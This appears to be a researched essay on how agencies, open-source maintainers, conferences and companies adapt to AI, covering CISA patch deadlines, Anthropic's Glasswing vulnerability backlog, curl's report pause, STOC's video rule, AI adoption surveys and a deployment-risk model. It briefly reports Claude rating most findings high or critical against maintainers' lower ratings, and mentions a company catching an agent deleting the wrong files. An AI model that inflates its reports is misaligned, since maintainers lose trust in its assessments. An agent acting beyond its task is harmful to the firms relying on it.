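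Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, still expected three-day deadlines to be frequent, and recent entries support him. In a sample of 17 entries due between 28 November and 17 December, 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* shows 11 with three-day deadlines and six with 14-day deadlines. This is compatible with CISA's 1 per cent figure, which covers all flaws on one agency's machines, including old ones that nobody attacks. The catalogue contains only flaws that attackers have used, and each needs only two more of the four criteria to get a three-day deadline.

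The three days include weekends and holidays. On 25 November, the day before Thanksgiving, CISA added several flaws to its catalogue that agencies had to fix by that Saturday. According to 0dayNews, 75 catalogue deadlines passed in the 60 days before 5 December, although no agency is likely to use all the affected products.

Agencies can defer so much work only because CISA rates most attacks as hard to automate. Both combinations that let an agency wait for an upgrade require a "no" on whether the attack can be automated. If AI let attackers reliably automate every attack, no repair could wait for an upgrade, and the 60 per cent in CISA's analysis would need repairs within 60 days. The deadline for many exposed flaws would fall from 14 days to three.

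That extreme is unlikely, since an attacker must also find and reach each target, which is hard on a closed internal network. But even a partial shift would add a lot of work and require CISA to update its published ratings promptly. Otherwise, agencies could meet every deadline while relying on ratings that reflect what attackers could automate a year earlier.

### Are agencies meeting the deadlines?

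Organisations were already slow to fix known flaws before the new rule. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which CISA officials quoted, found that organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose to 43 days, about three times the old two-week limit and 14 times the new three-day one. The median probably understates the delay, because it can hardly include the slowest cases when only about a quarter of the flaws were fixed. The figures cover organisations in general, so federal agencies may have done better.

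Several specialists doubted that agencies could move so fast. Kecia Hoyt of the security firm Flashpoint told Reuters that three days was "simply impossible for some environments", because staff must test a fix in detail before installing it. Nitin Natarajan, a former deputy director of CISA, supported shorter deadlines but warned that job cuts had weakened the agency that would have to manage them. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), described the timelines as "bordering on unrealistic" and said the guidance did not cover flaws that have no fix yet, or attacks that begin before CISA lists the flaw.

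An agency without a working fix can still comply by disabling the vulnerable system or disconnecting it from the internet, according to a Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald. That protects the system but may cut off the people who depend on it.

Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said agencies would be able to meet the deadline and that CISA had rejected a 24-hour limit so that they could. He also cited the 180 days agencies had to prepare and CISA's offer to help with forensic checks, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*.

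CISA was already setting short deadlines before December. In late October, attackers were exploiting flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* that the flaws could let attackers control government web servers without a password. As of Tuesday 27 October, agencies had until that Thursday to deal with them.

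Neither that report nor the 0dayNews tracker shows how many agencies finished in time. As of 5 December, two days before the new timelines become compulsory, there is public evidence of the deadlines CISA has set but little of the repairs themselves. CISA could count the repairs, because agencies report their progress through a federal dashboard. If it published the share of flaws with a three-day deadline that were fixed on time, that figure would show whether the last stage of the lag is over.

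### What happened outside the agencies

Much federal data sits on commercial cloud services, which need certification from the FedRAMP programme. Six days after the directive, FedRAMP (2026) announced that cloud providers must follow its new vulnerability rules by 7 December 2026 instead of 1 June 2027. It also brought the end of the grace period forward from January 2028 to 7 March 2027, after which it will revoke the certification of any service that does not comply. Providers could therefore lose their federal customers, which gives them a much stronger incentive to comply than agencies had under the 2021 directive.

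FedRAMP also declared that monthly scans, which most providers relied on, were insufficient. A flaw that appeared the day after a scan could go unnoticed for a month, ten times as long as the shortest deadline. Its new rules are stricter than CISA's on automation, since providers must assume that an attack can be automated unless they have evidence otherwise. If the payroll database ran on a certified cloud service, its owner could no longer leave the flaw until the next upgrade. But providers have more freedom in how they respond, because they can postpone the full repair if they change the system so that attackers can no longer reach the flaw or automate the attack.

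Agencies remain responsible for their cloud services, even those FedRAMP has certified. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) criticised this as unusually onerous, because it removes much of the reason for certification.

The deadlines may also affect companies that CISA has no power over. CISA told agencies to review their contracts, so suppliers' next contracts may include the new deadlines. *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise* (Rosanes, 2026) suggested that insurers might adopt the directive as a benchmark. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, told CyberScoop that India and the United Kingdom had issued similar guidance.

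### How much of the change was due to AI?

The old deadlines were already too long before AI models could hack well. The 2021 directive stated that attackers had exploited fewer than 4 per cent of known flaws. Of those, they used 42 per cent on the day of disclosure, half within two days and three-quarters within 28 days. A two-week deadline could not protect anyone from the half used within two days. CISA had also written in 2019 that the time between discovery and exploitation was shrinking. Counted from the 2021 figures, the lag to the new rule was more than four and a half years, not 64 days.

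Most of the new rule's design is older than Mythos Preview as well. It closely follows a Carnegie Mellon University method for ranking vulnerabilities, which CISA was already recommending under the 2021 directive. CISA's deadlines for exploited flaws had also been getting shorter. The security researcher Glenn Thorpe told Reuters that agencies typically got three weeks but had recently been getting about two.

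AI better explains why CISA acted when it did, and probably why it chose three days. Reuters's sources linked the proposal to the new models within a month of Anthropic's announcement, and the executive order that called for directives was about AI. CISA was more cautious in public. It said in its announcement that AI "may further narrow the time" between a fix and an attack (CISA, 2026), and Butera listed AI as one of several reasons for the change.

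FedRAMP proposed its new rules in August 2025, eight months before Mythos Preview. It already had a date for making them compulsory when CISA issued its directive, and it then brought that date forward by 176 days. If worry about AI explains the directive's timing, that worry sped up a reform already under way by roughly six months.

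## What happens to review when AI multiplies the work submitted?

A federal agency can install a fix within three days only if someone has already confirmed the flaw and written the fix. Volunteers do that work for much of the software on the internet, and AI tools now send them far more reports. Scientific conferences have a similar problem with papers. In both cases, the review rules relied on submissions taking a lot of effort, which kept the numbers down. AI has reduced that effort much more than it has reduced the effort of reviewing.

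### A simple queue

Suppose a software project receives *a* reports a week and its maintainers, the people who look after the code, can review *r* a week. If *a* is larger than *r*, the backlog grows by *a* − *r* every week and contains (*a* − *r*)*t* reports after *t* weeks. Maintainers who take reports in order will then need (*a* − *r*)*t* / *r* weeks to reach a new one.

A project that receives 10 reports a week and can review 12 keeps up. Suppose AI raises arrivals tenfold, to 100, and the project doubles its reviewers, who can then handle 24. The backlog grows by 76 reports a week. After half a year it reaches 1,976, and a report sent then will wait about 82 weeks for an answer. Doubling the reviewers again would still leave the backlog growing by 52 a week. If the project's rules promise an answer within days, its reviewers can't meet that deadline.

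The model leaves out people who give up when the wait is long. It also treats review as one step, when most reviews have several, each with its own queue, so speeding up one step moves the backlog to the next.

### From candidate to fix

Project Glasswing gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The scan produced candidates, which are suspected flaws that no person has checked. One of six outside security firms reproduces a candidate, judges whether it is real and how serious it is, and writes a private report for the project's maintainers, who then design and test a fix and release a new version. Anthropic normally publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if that is sooner. Some maintainers ask for the candidates directly, without the outside review.

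One flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found a way to forge certificates so that a fake bank website would look genuine. The maintainers have fixed the flaw, but devices running the old version stay exposed until someone updates them.

The table compares the counts Anthropic (2026) published on 22 May with those on its 2 November dashboard. The May counts cover only Mythos Preview, while the November counts include other Claude models.

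| Step | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Claude found (candidates) | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Outside firms reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Firms confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Maintainers received without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Maintainers received in total | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Maintainers fixed | 97 | 629 |

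Between the two dates, the list gained about 640 candidates a week. The firms reviewed about 190 a week, and another 90 or so went straight to maintainers. By November, about 28,000 candidates had been neither reviewed nor sent to maintainers. At that combined pace, clearing them would take about two years even if Claude found nothing more.

After review, confirmed findings wait in another queue to be reported to maintainers. The firms had confirmed 4,147 more findings than maintainers had received from them, up from a gap of 1,259 in May. Some of these are duplicates or flaws that nobody intends to fix, but Anthropic acknowledges that it lacks the capacity to report many real ones.

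Maintainers received about 150 reports a week and fixed about 23. In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of fixes: most reports were recent, some fixes went uncounted, and maintainers were overloaded. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. The first reason is now weaker, because the 90-day window for everything reported by 22 May closed in August. Even if all 629 fixes had gone to those 1,596 reports, fewer than 40 per cent would have been fixed by November, though Anthropic has since found that some reports were duplicates. The share of reports that maintainers acknowledged also fell, from 91 to 71 per cent.

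Anthropic sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, an average of about seven and a half each, which would not overwhelm a typical project on their own. But maintainers also receive reports from other people using AI tools. Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for handling vulnerabilities, points out in Luta Security's *AI Vulnerability Coordination at Vulnapalooza* (2026) that people must still test AI-written fixes in case they break something. She expects a second bottleneck when organisations have to install all the new fixes.

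### Are the findings weak, or the figures misread?

Patrick Garrity, in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), called the November figures "a staggering failure". By his count, Anthropic had marked 217 of 37,966 findings as fixed. Since 8 September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest, but anyone can check its arithmetic.

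The figure of 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, while the dashboard counts 629 fixes. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out this difference in *Glasswing* two days after VulnCheck's article appeared. Garrity (2026) had himself noticed a similar difference in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, when the ledger had 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. The ledger then gained 15 fixes while the dashboard gained 208, so the claim that fixes have stalled is probably wrong. The counts may differ because Anthropic withholds details from the ledger until the disclosure window closes, which can be weeks after a fix.

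Comparing 217 with 37,966 is also unfair to maintainers, who cannot fix flaws they have not heard about. They had fixed 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them, up from 6 per cent in May.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the ledger's 1,654 duplicates are cases where two of Anthropic's own findings turned out to be the same flaw. Garrity took them as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. His worry has some support elsewhere, since in September he found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's own duplicates also burden maintainers, who had evidently received reports of many flaws more than once. By October, Anthropic had sent them nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports. The November dashboard shows 3,225 because Anthropic stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings.

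The ledger also leaves out most of what Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than the ledger's total for all projects. Business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable public model. Anthropic explains that these companies were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Repairs evidently can go much faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also employs the people who fix it.

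VulnCheck has a better case on quality. Anthropic reports that 94.2 per cent of reviewed findings were real, but reviewers have seen only 17 per cent of the candidates, and the findings counted as real include duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix. Severity ratings are less reliable. Of the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. If nearly every report is rated urgent, the rating doesn't help maintainers decide which to read first.

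The maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl had a worse experience. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, received 45 reports from Anthropic (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Of the 34 that VulnCheck counts as published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still undecided. Curl is an unusually hard test because AI tools had already searched its code. These reports also seem to have come through a service that skips human review.

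Garrity adds that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws he could trace to Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the findings were unimportant, because attackers exploit only a small fraction of known flaws, according to CISA's 2021 figures, and Glasswing is meant to fix flaws before anyone attacks them.

Anthropic agrees with its critic about the bottleneck. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity". The new service, OSS Scanner, sends reports straight from the model to projects that sign up. This removes the queue at the outside firms, but maintainers have to do the work those firms did. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) therefore recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with serious, verified reports, which excludes the projects under most strain.

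### Maintainers close the door

By early June 2026, curl was receiving more than one vulnerability report a day. Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week June 5, 2026*, described a "tsunami of high quality vulnerability reports". Thirteen confirmed flaws were waiting for the next release, more than for any previous release. The maintainers could not solve the problem by rejecting bad reports, because many of the reports were good.

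On 15 June, curl (2026) announced a "summer of bliss" in which it would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August, except from customers with paid support contracts. It also postponed its August release by two weeks, to 2 September. The maintainers did this even though they belong to the scheme that assigns CVE numbers (the standard public identifiers for vulnerabilities), and its rules require an answer within 72 hours in some critical cases. No emergency arose, and they used the time to rest and to review features that had waited for months, according to curl's *What the bliss taught us* (2026). Stenberg acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether attackers had gained from the break.

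The queue model predicts at least 30 reports on the day curl reopened. The project received seven in the first week, one of which was a confirmed minor flaw (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week August 8, 2026*). Some people may have lost interest or turned to other projects, or their tools may have found less. If people gave up, the pause reduced the work as well as delaying it, but it may also have kept the maintainers from learning about real flaws.

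The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, followed curl's example. Its team for assigning CVE numbers stopped work and issued none from 17 September to 6 October, but kept a channel open for emergencies. The OpenJS Foundation (2026) explained that AI had made reports easier to produce but not to handle, and that many needed careful work to separate real flaws from noise. Gascón (2026) reports in *Newsletter #017* that nobody needed the emergency channel and that slightly fewer reports than usual arrived. Despite the pause, September was the team's busiest month, with 34 CVE numbers published. By 25 October it had published 146 in the year, compared with three in all of 2025.

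The main benefit of a pause is that tired volunteers may stay, though nobody reviews any faster. In a team of five, one resignation cuts the review rate, *r*, by a fifth. The OpenJS Foundation improvised its earlier break but now treats planned breaks as a regular part of its work, and it has announced another from 18 December to 4 January.

OpenJS also tried to increase capacity. Node.js, its best-known project, cut its security release process from 36 steps to seven and began using a language model to help sort reports, according to the OpenJS Foundation. In September the foundation started an industry-funded programme to pay for bug bounties and support maintainers. Curl chose stricter sorting. Since 26 October it has required reports of low and medium severity to be submitted publicly, according to Cornelißen. Stenberg dated the surge to about February, so curl took roughly four months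 to announce a pause and eight to adopt a lasting rule.

### A conference asks for videos

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* had forecast 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new limits. Submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR grew faster, from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

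STOC's committee does not object to AI-written papers because they are wrong. It fears that people can now solve important problems with AI without understanding the problem or the solution, and that they will then give talks and be unable to answer basic questions. It adopted five main rules as experiments:

- Each author may appear on at most five submissions.
- Authors must give their names, and all of them must be human.
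- Authors must post their papers publicly.
- An author must explain the paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models but must disclose how, and reviewers need the authors' consent.

The five-paper limit restricts only prolific authors. It doesn't stop 200 newcomers from submitting one paper each, although the committee is particularly concerned about people from outside the field.

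The video requirement shifts some of the burden of proof to the submitter. Authors who understand their paper can record a video in an afternoon, while those who don't would first have to learn it. AI may help with the slides but cannot give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without judging the mathematics. Reviewers need not watch the videos. Watching them all would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members if they divided the work equally. Papers without a video by 16 November counted as withdrawn, so the committee may have fewer than 1,665 to review.

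Two of the rules could raise reviewing capacity. Reviewers can put public papers into a language model because the papers are no longer confidential, and naming authors makes it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest. But reviewers would have to work about twice as fast to handle 1,665 papers in the time that 800 used to take, and STOC has published no evidence that language models save that much time. For now, the rules mostly limit submissions and give authors more work.

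The new rules also have drawbacks. Without anonymity, reviewers may favour famous names. A brilliant but nervous speaker could lose a place to a fluent one. STOC will notify authors on 1 February 2027, and the talks in June will show whether the accepted authors can explain their work.

### Ration, triage, automate or ask for proof?

| Response | Example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ration submissions | Curl's closed month, STOC's five-paper limit | Good work arrives late or never |
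| Triage by importance | Curl's public route for less serious flaws | A flaw that someone underrates may become public before a fix exists |
| Automate checking | The Node.js report sorter | Nobody notices mistakes that the AI tools share |
| Shift proof to the submitter | STOC's videos | People with good work but little time or skill for the proof drop out |

Automated checking works best when most submissions are bad. The project described earlier receives 100 reports a week and can review 24. If 20 of the reports are real, a filter that passes 90 per cent of the real reports and 5 per cent of the rest leaves 22, so the reviewers can keep up. It also discards two real reports a week, or about 50 in half a year. If 80 of the reports are real, the same filter passes 73, three times what the reviewers can handle. The share of AI reports that are real has been rising. On the CyberGym benchmark,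 according to Anthropic, models went from finding under 20 per cent of vulnerabilities in early 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026.

When most reports are real, maintainers need severity ratings they can trust to decide which flaws to fix first. Claude's inflated ratings suggest that a model should not make that decision alone. Scientific conferences have been cautious too. Authors submitting to AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, receive an AI review in addition to the human ones, according to the timetable in its *Call for Papers*.

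Asking submitters for proof has produced the best results so far, though on a small scale. Cornelißen uses AI to search for flaws and checks each finding before he reports it, with evidence that the maintainers can follow. He has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, which have fixed 80 per cent of them, compared with 12 per cent for Anthropic's reports. He is describing his own service, and 15 projects may not be typical. Checking each finding also limits how many he can report. Anthropic's outside firms do the same kind of checking, so tens of thousands of its candidate flaws are still waiting to be checked before they can be sent to maintainers. That spares the volunteers, but an attacker could independently find and exploit any real flaws among those candidates.

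## Why do companies use AI before they reorganise around it?

Curl and STOC changed their rules because outsiders were sending them more work than they could review. Most companies that use AI don't have this problem. They can buy a tool, let employees use it in their existing jobs and put off the harder decisions about rules and organisation.

A company's delay has three parts. The lag before use runs from a tool's release to the day the company's staff start working with it. The other two lags start that day. The lag before rules ends when the company has settled what the tool may do and who checks it, and the lag before redesign ends when the company has rearranged the work itself. Surveys count how many companies have reached the end of each lag, but none measures the lags in months.

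### From release to use

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 per cent said yes in September 2023, ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By late 2025 about 10 per cent did. The Bureau then widened its question from producing goods and services to any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 per cent, so results from before and after the change are not directly comparable. On the new question, the share stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December to early May, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026). By December 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, about a quarter of American firms reported using AI, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

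That headline figure counts every firm equally, regardless of size. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighted the same survey by employment, which raised the share around the turn of the year from 18 to 32 per cent. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 per cent used AI.

Surveys of employees give higher figures still. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 53 per cent of US employees told Gallup in the third quarter of 2026 that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 per cent used it daily. Gallup's samples are large (23,717 employees in the February round), but the 53 per cent includes anyone who has opened a chatbot just three times this year. The daily figure is a better guide to how many people's work depends on AI.

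A company that already subscribes to a chatbot may start using a much more capable model without delay, because the supplier can replace the old one overnight. Any rules the company wrote for the old model then apply to the new one.

### Use without rules

Some employees use AI before their employer has adopted it, which Kreps called shadow use when soldiers did it. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 52 per cent of employees used AI at work, but only 47 per cent said their organisation had integrated it. So at least 5 per cent of employees, or about one AI user in ten, used AI without saying that their employer had adopted it. One in five employees did not know whether their employer had.

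The other pair comes from late 2025. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November, while the firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI accounted for 32 per cent of employment. The two surveys don't cover quite the same people, because the Census Bureau's leaves out government offices. If they did, and both were right, at least 9 per cent of workers would have been using AI at firms that did not report any. According to TechInformed, the Federal Reserve's list of reasons for such gaps includes managers and staff knowing different things.

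Neither comparison shows that anyone broke a rule, because many of these employers may not have had one. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) asked about this directly in a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries. Nearly half of the employees who used AI admitted using it in ways that broke company policy, and only about two in five said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. The survey ended in early 2025, so these figures may have changed a lot.

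Reorganising matters more when companies use agents, because an agent can act on a company's systems while a chatbot mostly produces text. In *The State of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), McKinsey's annual survey, 40 per cent of respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22 per cent.

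Controls have not kept up with companies' use of AI. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74 per cent of organisations gave agents more privileges than they needed and only 22 per cent applied their access-control frameworks consistently. The 22 per cent is the best available figure for how far rules lag behind use, but it measures practice, and the share of companies with a written rule for agents could be much higher. Choi also cites IBM's finding that 97 per cent of organisations with an AI-related security incident lacked proper access controls, which is hard to interpret without the same figure for organisations that had no incident.

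### The same jobs, done faster

The most useful source on redesign is McKinsey's survey, which drew 1,719 online responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. McKinsey weighted the responses by each country's share of world output. Eighty per cent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37 per cent attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same as in 2025.

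Both can be true if the time people save does not shorten the whole process. Suppose an engineer spends four hours drafting a safety report, and three managers then take ten working days to approve it. If AI halves the drafting time, the engineer saves two hours, but the customer still waits ten working days for the approval. Kemp's November survey is consistent with this. Frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in how they collaborated. In an earlier Gallup survey, only about 10 per cent strongly agreed that AI had transformed how work got done in their organisation, according to The National CIO Review's *Workplace AI Growth Continues Despite Limited System Change*.

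Tinkoff and colleagues single out 92 "high performers", respondents who attribute at least 5 per cent of operating profit to AI and call its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of them said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned its workflows, compared with a quarter of the other 1,429 AI users. Across both groups, about 28 per cent reported such a redesign, ignoring the survey weights.

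McKinsey, which sells advice on such reorganisations, presents redesign as part of what sets successful companies apart. About 425 respondents reported a redesign, and only around 68 of them, or one in six, were high performers, compared with about one in 45 of those who reported no redesign. Redesign therefore goes with success, but most companies that try it have not become high performers, or not yet. Successful companies may simply have more money to spend on reorganising, and the same person judged both the redesign and the profit.

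### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

Electricity is an older example of a technology that took decades to bring American factories large gains. The economist Paul David examined why in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison's power station in New York began supplying customers in 1882, but at the end of the century electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machines.

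In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the machines close to the shaft. Many of those who bought an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts, belts and building. That saved some fuel. The bigger gains came from giving every machine its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on one floor, and stop one without stopping the others. But this often required a new building, and few owners would scrap one that was still sound. By 1920, electricity drove only about half of factory machinery. Productivity then grew much faster during the 1920s, and David found that the spread of electric motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration.

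An office does not need a new building to use AI, so the wait should be shorter this time. But approval chains, job descriptions and contracts can keep work in its old order, much as the shaft did.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson made a general argument from this kind of history in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A company that adopts such a technology has to train people, write procedures and reorganise teams. Statisticians count the hours spent on this work but mostly do not count the result as output, so measured productivity falls. Later the new procedures raise output, but statisticians do not count them as an input, so measured productivity overstates the gain. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, forming a J.

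Suppose a firm has 100 people who each produce one unit a year. Ten of them spend two years reorganising the work around AI. From the third year everyone is back at their usual jobs, and output reaches 108. If the reorganisation, which took 20 person-years, has to return 20 per cent a year to be worthwhile, a full account would add four units to the firm's yearly inputs.

| Year | Measured output | Measured productivity | Productivity with the reorganisation counted |
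|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 2 | 90 | 0.90 | (90 + 10) / 100 = 1.00 |
| 3 onwards | 108 | 1.08 | 108 / (100 + 4) = 1.04 |

The firm could instead give everyone a chatbot, change nothing else and produce 102 units a year from the start. After four years it would have made eight more units in total than it would have without AI, whereas if it had reorganised it would still have made four fewer. Reorganising would catch up with the chatbot only after six years. A manager who expects to change jobs before then has good reason to buy the chatbot.

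Fast progress in AI gives companies even more reason to wait. If new models made each redesign obsolete after four years, the firm would start again before recovering its costs, and would lose four units in every cycle. Factory owners faced less of this risk, because an electric motor bought in 1920 still suited the same layout in 1930.

The J-curve has some support from earlier technology. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the level of US productivity in 2017 would be about 16 per cent above the official figure if it counted the hidden investment that went with computers and software. They inferred the size of that investment from what investors paid for companies, so overvalued shares would inflate the estimate.

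The evidence for this theory is thin in the case of AI. The theory predicts flat profits during the dip, but profits would also be flat if AI did little for them. In March 2026, Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, although it found gains of around 30 per cent in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*). A better test would follow the same companies over time. McKinsey has 552 respondents who answered in both 2025 and 2026, and could check whether those who reported a redesign in 2025 were more likely to report new profits in 2026.

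### When keeping the old model makes sense

A company may also hold back because its controls are too weak for the new model. Choi's paper is a mathematical model of that choice. A firm decides how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on defending it (*d*). It takes three things as given: how capable the AI is (θ), how ready its organisation is to use it (μ) and how severe a security breach would be (λ). Its profit is

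(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + *d*)] × λαθ − *d*

The first two terms are the benefit of AI, which tails off as deployment spreads. The third term is the expected loss from a breach, which is the probability of a breach, α/(α + *d*), multiplied by the damage it does, λαθ. The last term is the cost of defence.

The argument depends on the θ in the damage term. Companies give a better model more valuable work, which requires access to more data and permission to take more actions. Choi does not assume that a better model is more dangerous in itself. A firm with good controls can limit access to what each task needs. A firm with weak controls grants broad access, so whoever hijacks the model can do more harm.

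If λθ is above 1, the firm's best spending on defence is α(√(λθ) − 1). Putting that back into the profit formula gives the best level of deployment:

α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

A small rise in capability increases θ in this formula by the same amount, but it increases the subtracted term by √(λ/θ) times as much. When θ is smaller than λ, the subtracted term grows faster, so the firm should deploy AI less widely as the AI improves. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. (If λθ is 1 or less, the firm spends nothing on defence, and deployment falls with capability whenever λ is above 1.) The paradox doesn't occur when λ is at most 1, or when controls are good enough that a better model gets no extra access.

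Choi illustrates the choice between an old model (θ = 0.5) and a new one (θ = 2), with μ = 2 and λ scaled to IBM's average breach cost for each industry.

| Industry | Severity, λ | Profit with the old model | Profit with the new model | Upgrade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.71 | 2.30 | 3.42 | Yes |
| Industrial | 1.14 | 1.86 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Financial services | 1.25 | 1.76 | 1.69 | No |
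| Healthcare | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.50 | No |

Upgrading would cut the healthcare firm's profit by more than half. By the same formulas, it should keep the old model until it can get one with θ above 4.5, more than twice as capable as the one it turned down. Alternatively, if it improved its controls enough to reduce λ from 2 to about 1.2, the new model would already be worth having. Such a firm is slow to use new models because it is slow to develop rules for them, so a manager would do better to work on the rules than to push for faster adoption.

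The model is theoretical, and its numbers are only illustrations. Its units of capability are arbitrary, so a hospital can't find its own position in the table. The model covers one firm at one moment and assumes that attackers don't adapt and that AI doesn't help defenders. Its treatment of attackers seems the most doubtful part. Criminals can use newer AI models whether or not their victim does, so using an old one may protect a company less than the formula implies.

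Choi proposes testing the theory with data on how companies respond as AI improves. Deployment should grow slowly or shrink where breaches are costly and controls are weak, and this effect should fade in companies with better controls. If companies with costly breaches and weak controls steadily expanded their use of AI instead, the theory would not describe them. The full test isn't possible yet, because no existing dataset records how much access companies give to models of different capability. Simply comparing hospitals with shops would not settle the question, because regulators approve some medical AI in stages, which slows hospitals for a separate reason. It is also not clear that healthcare is holding back. Healthcare respondents to McKinsey's survey were among the most likely to say that their organisation had built software with coding agents instead of buying it, though there were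 only 47 of them and the software may not have handled patient records.

### Do companies learn faster than armies?

Companies should in some ways adapt more readily than armies. An army in peacetime can keep a poor doctrine for decades without finding out, while a company that falls behind loses customers. Companies also see the results of ordinary decisions within months. Their forecasts about AI have improved, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed. In late 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, and it grew by 14 per cent. In late 2025 just over 20 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were. Companies are worse at predicting reorganisation. In 2025, 32 per cent of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14 per cent of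 the 2026 respondents reported that it had.

But the quick feedback is mostly about sales and costs. Serious breaches, like wars, are rare, and a company with careless rules for its agents may go years without one. Managers therefore learn whether a tool saves time long before they learn whether their controls work, which is probably a large part of why companies' use of AI is so far ahead of their rules for it. Competition can make this worse. Choi notes that a firm might adopt a new model because its rivals have, even when it would be better off with the old one.

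Companies also learn less from one another's failures than militaries do. Militaries can study captured enemy equipment, as Russian specialists did with Bumblebee drones. A company that abandons a redesign, or catches an agent deleting the wrong files, can often keep quiet about it, and its competitors go on to make the same mistake.

Finally, few companies rehearse a new way of working before they depend on it. The American naval officers who rehearsed carrier battles in the 1920s had time because there was no war to fight, but a company's staff have orders to fill every day. Taking ten people in a hundred off their usual work to practise with agents reduces output by as much as the dip in the J-curve example, and brings no benefit that quarter.

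## When does changing too fast do harm?

Skipping rehearsal is most dangerous when an organisation gives up its old methods before it knows whether the new ones work. Kuo explains in *Dangerous Changes* (*International Security*, 2022) why armed forces sometimes take that risk. His main example is the British army, which built a radical tank force between the world wars and then lost repeatedly to a German army that had changed its methods less.

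### How a service weakens itself

A military service takes the money and people for a major innovation partly from older capabilities, so it becomes stronger only if the innovation adds more fighting power than the cuts remove.

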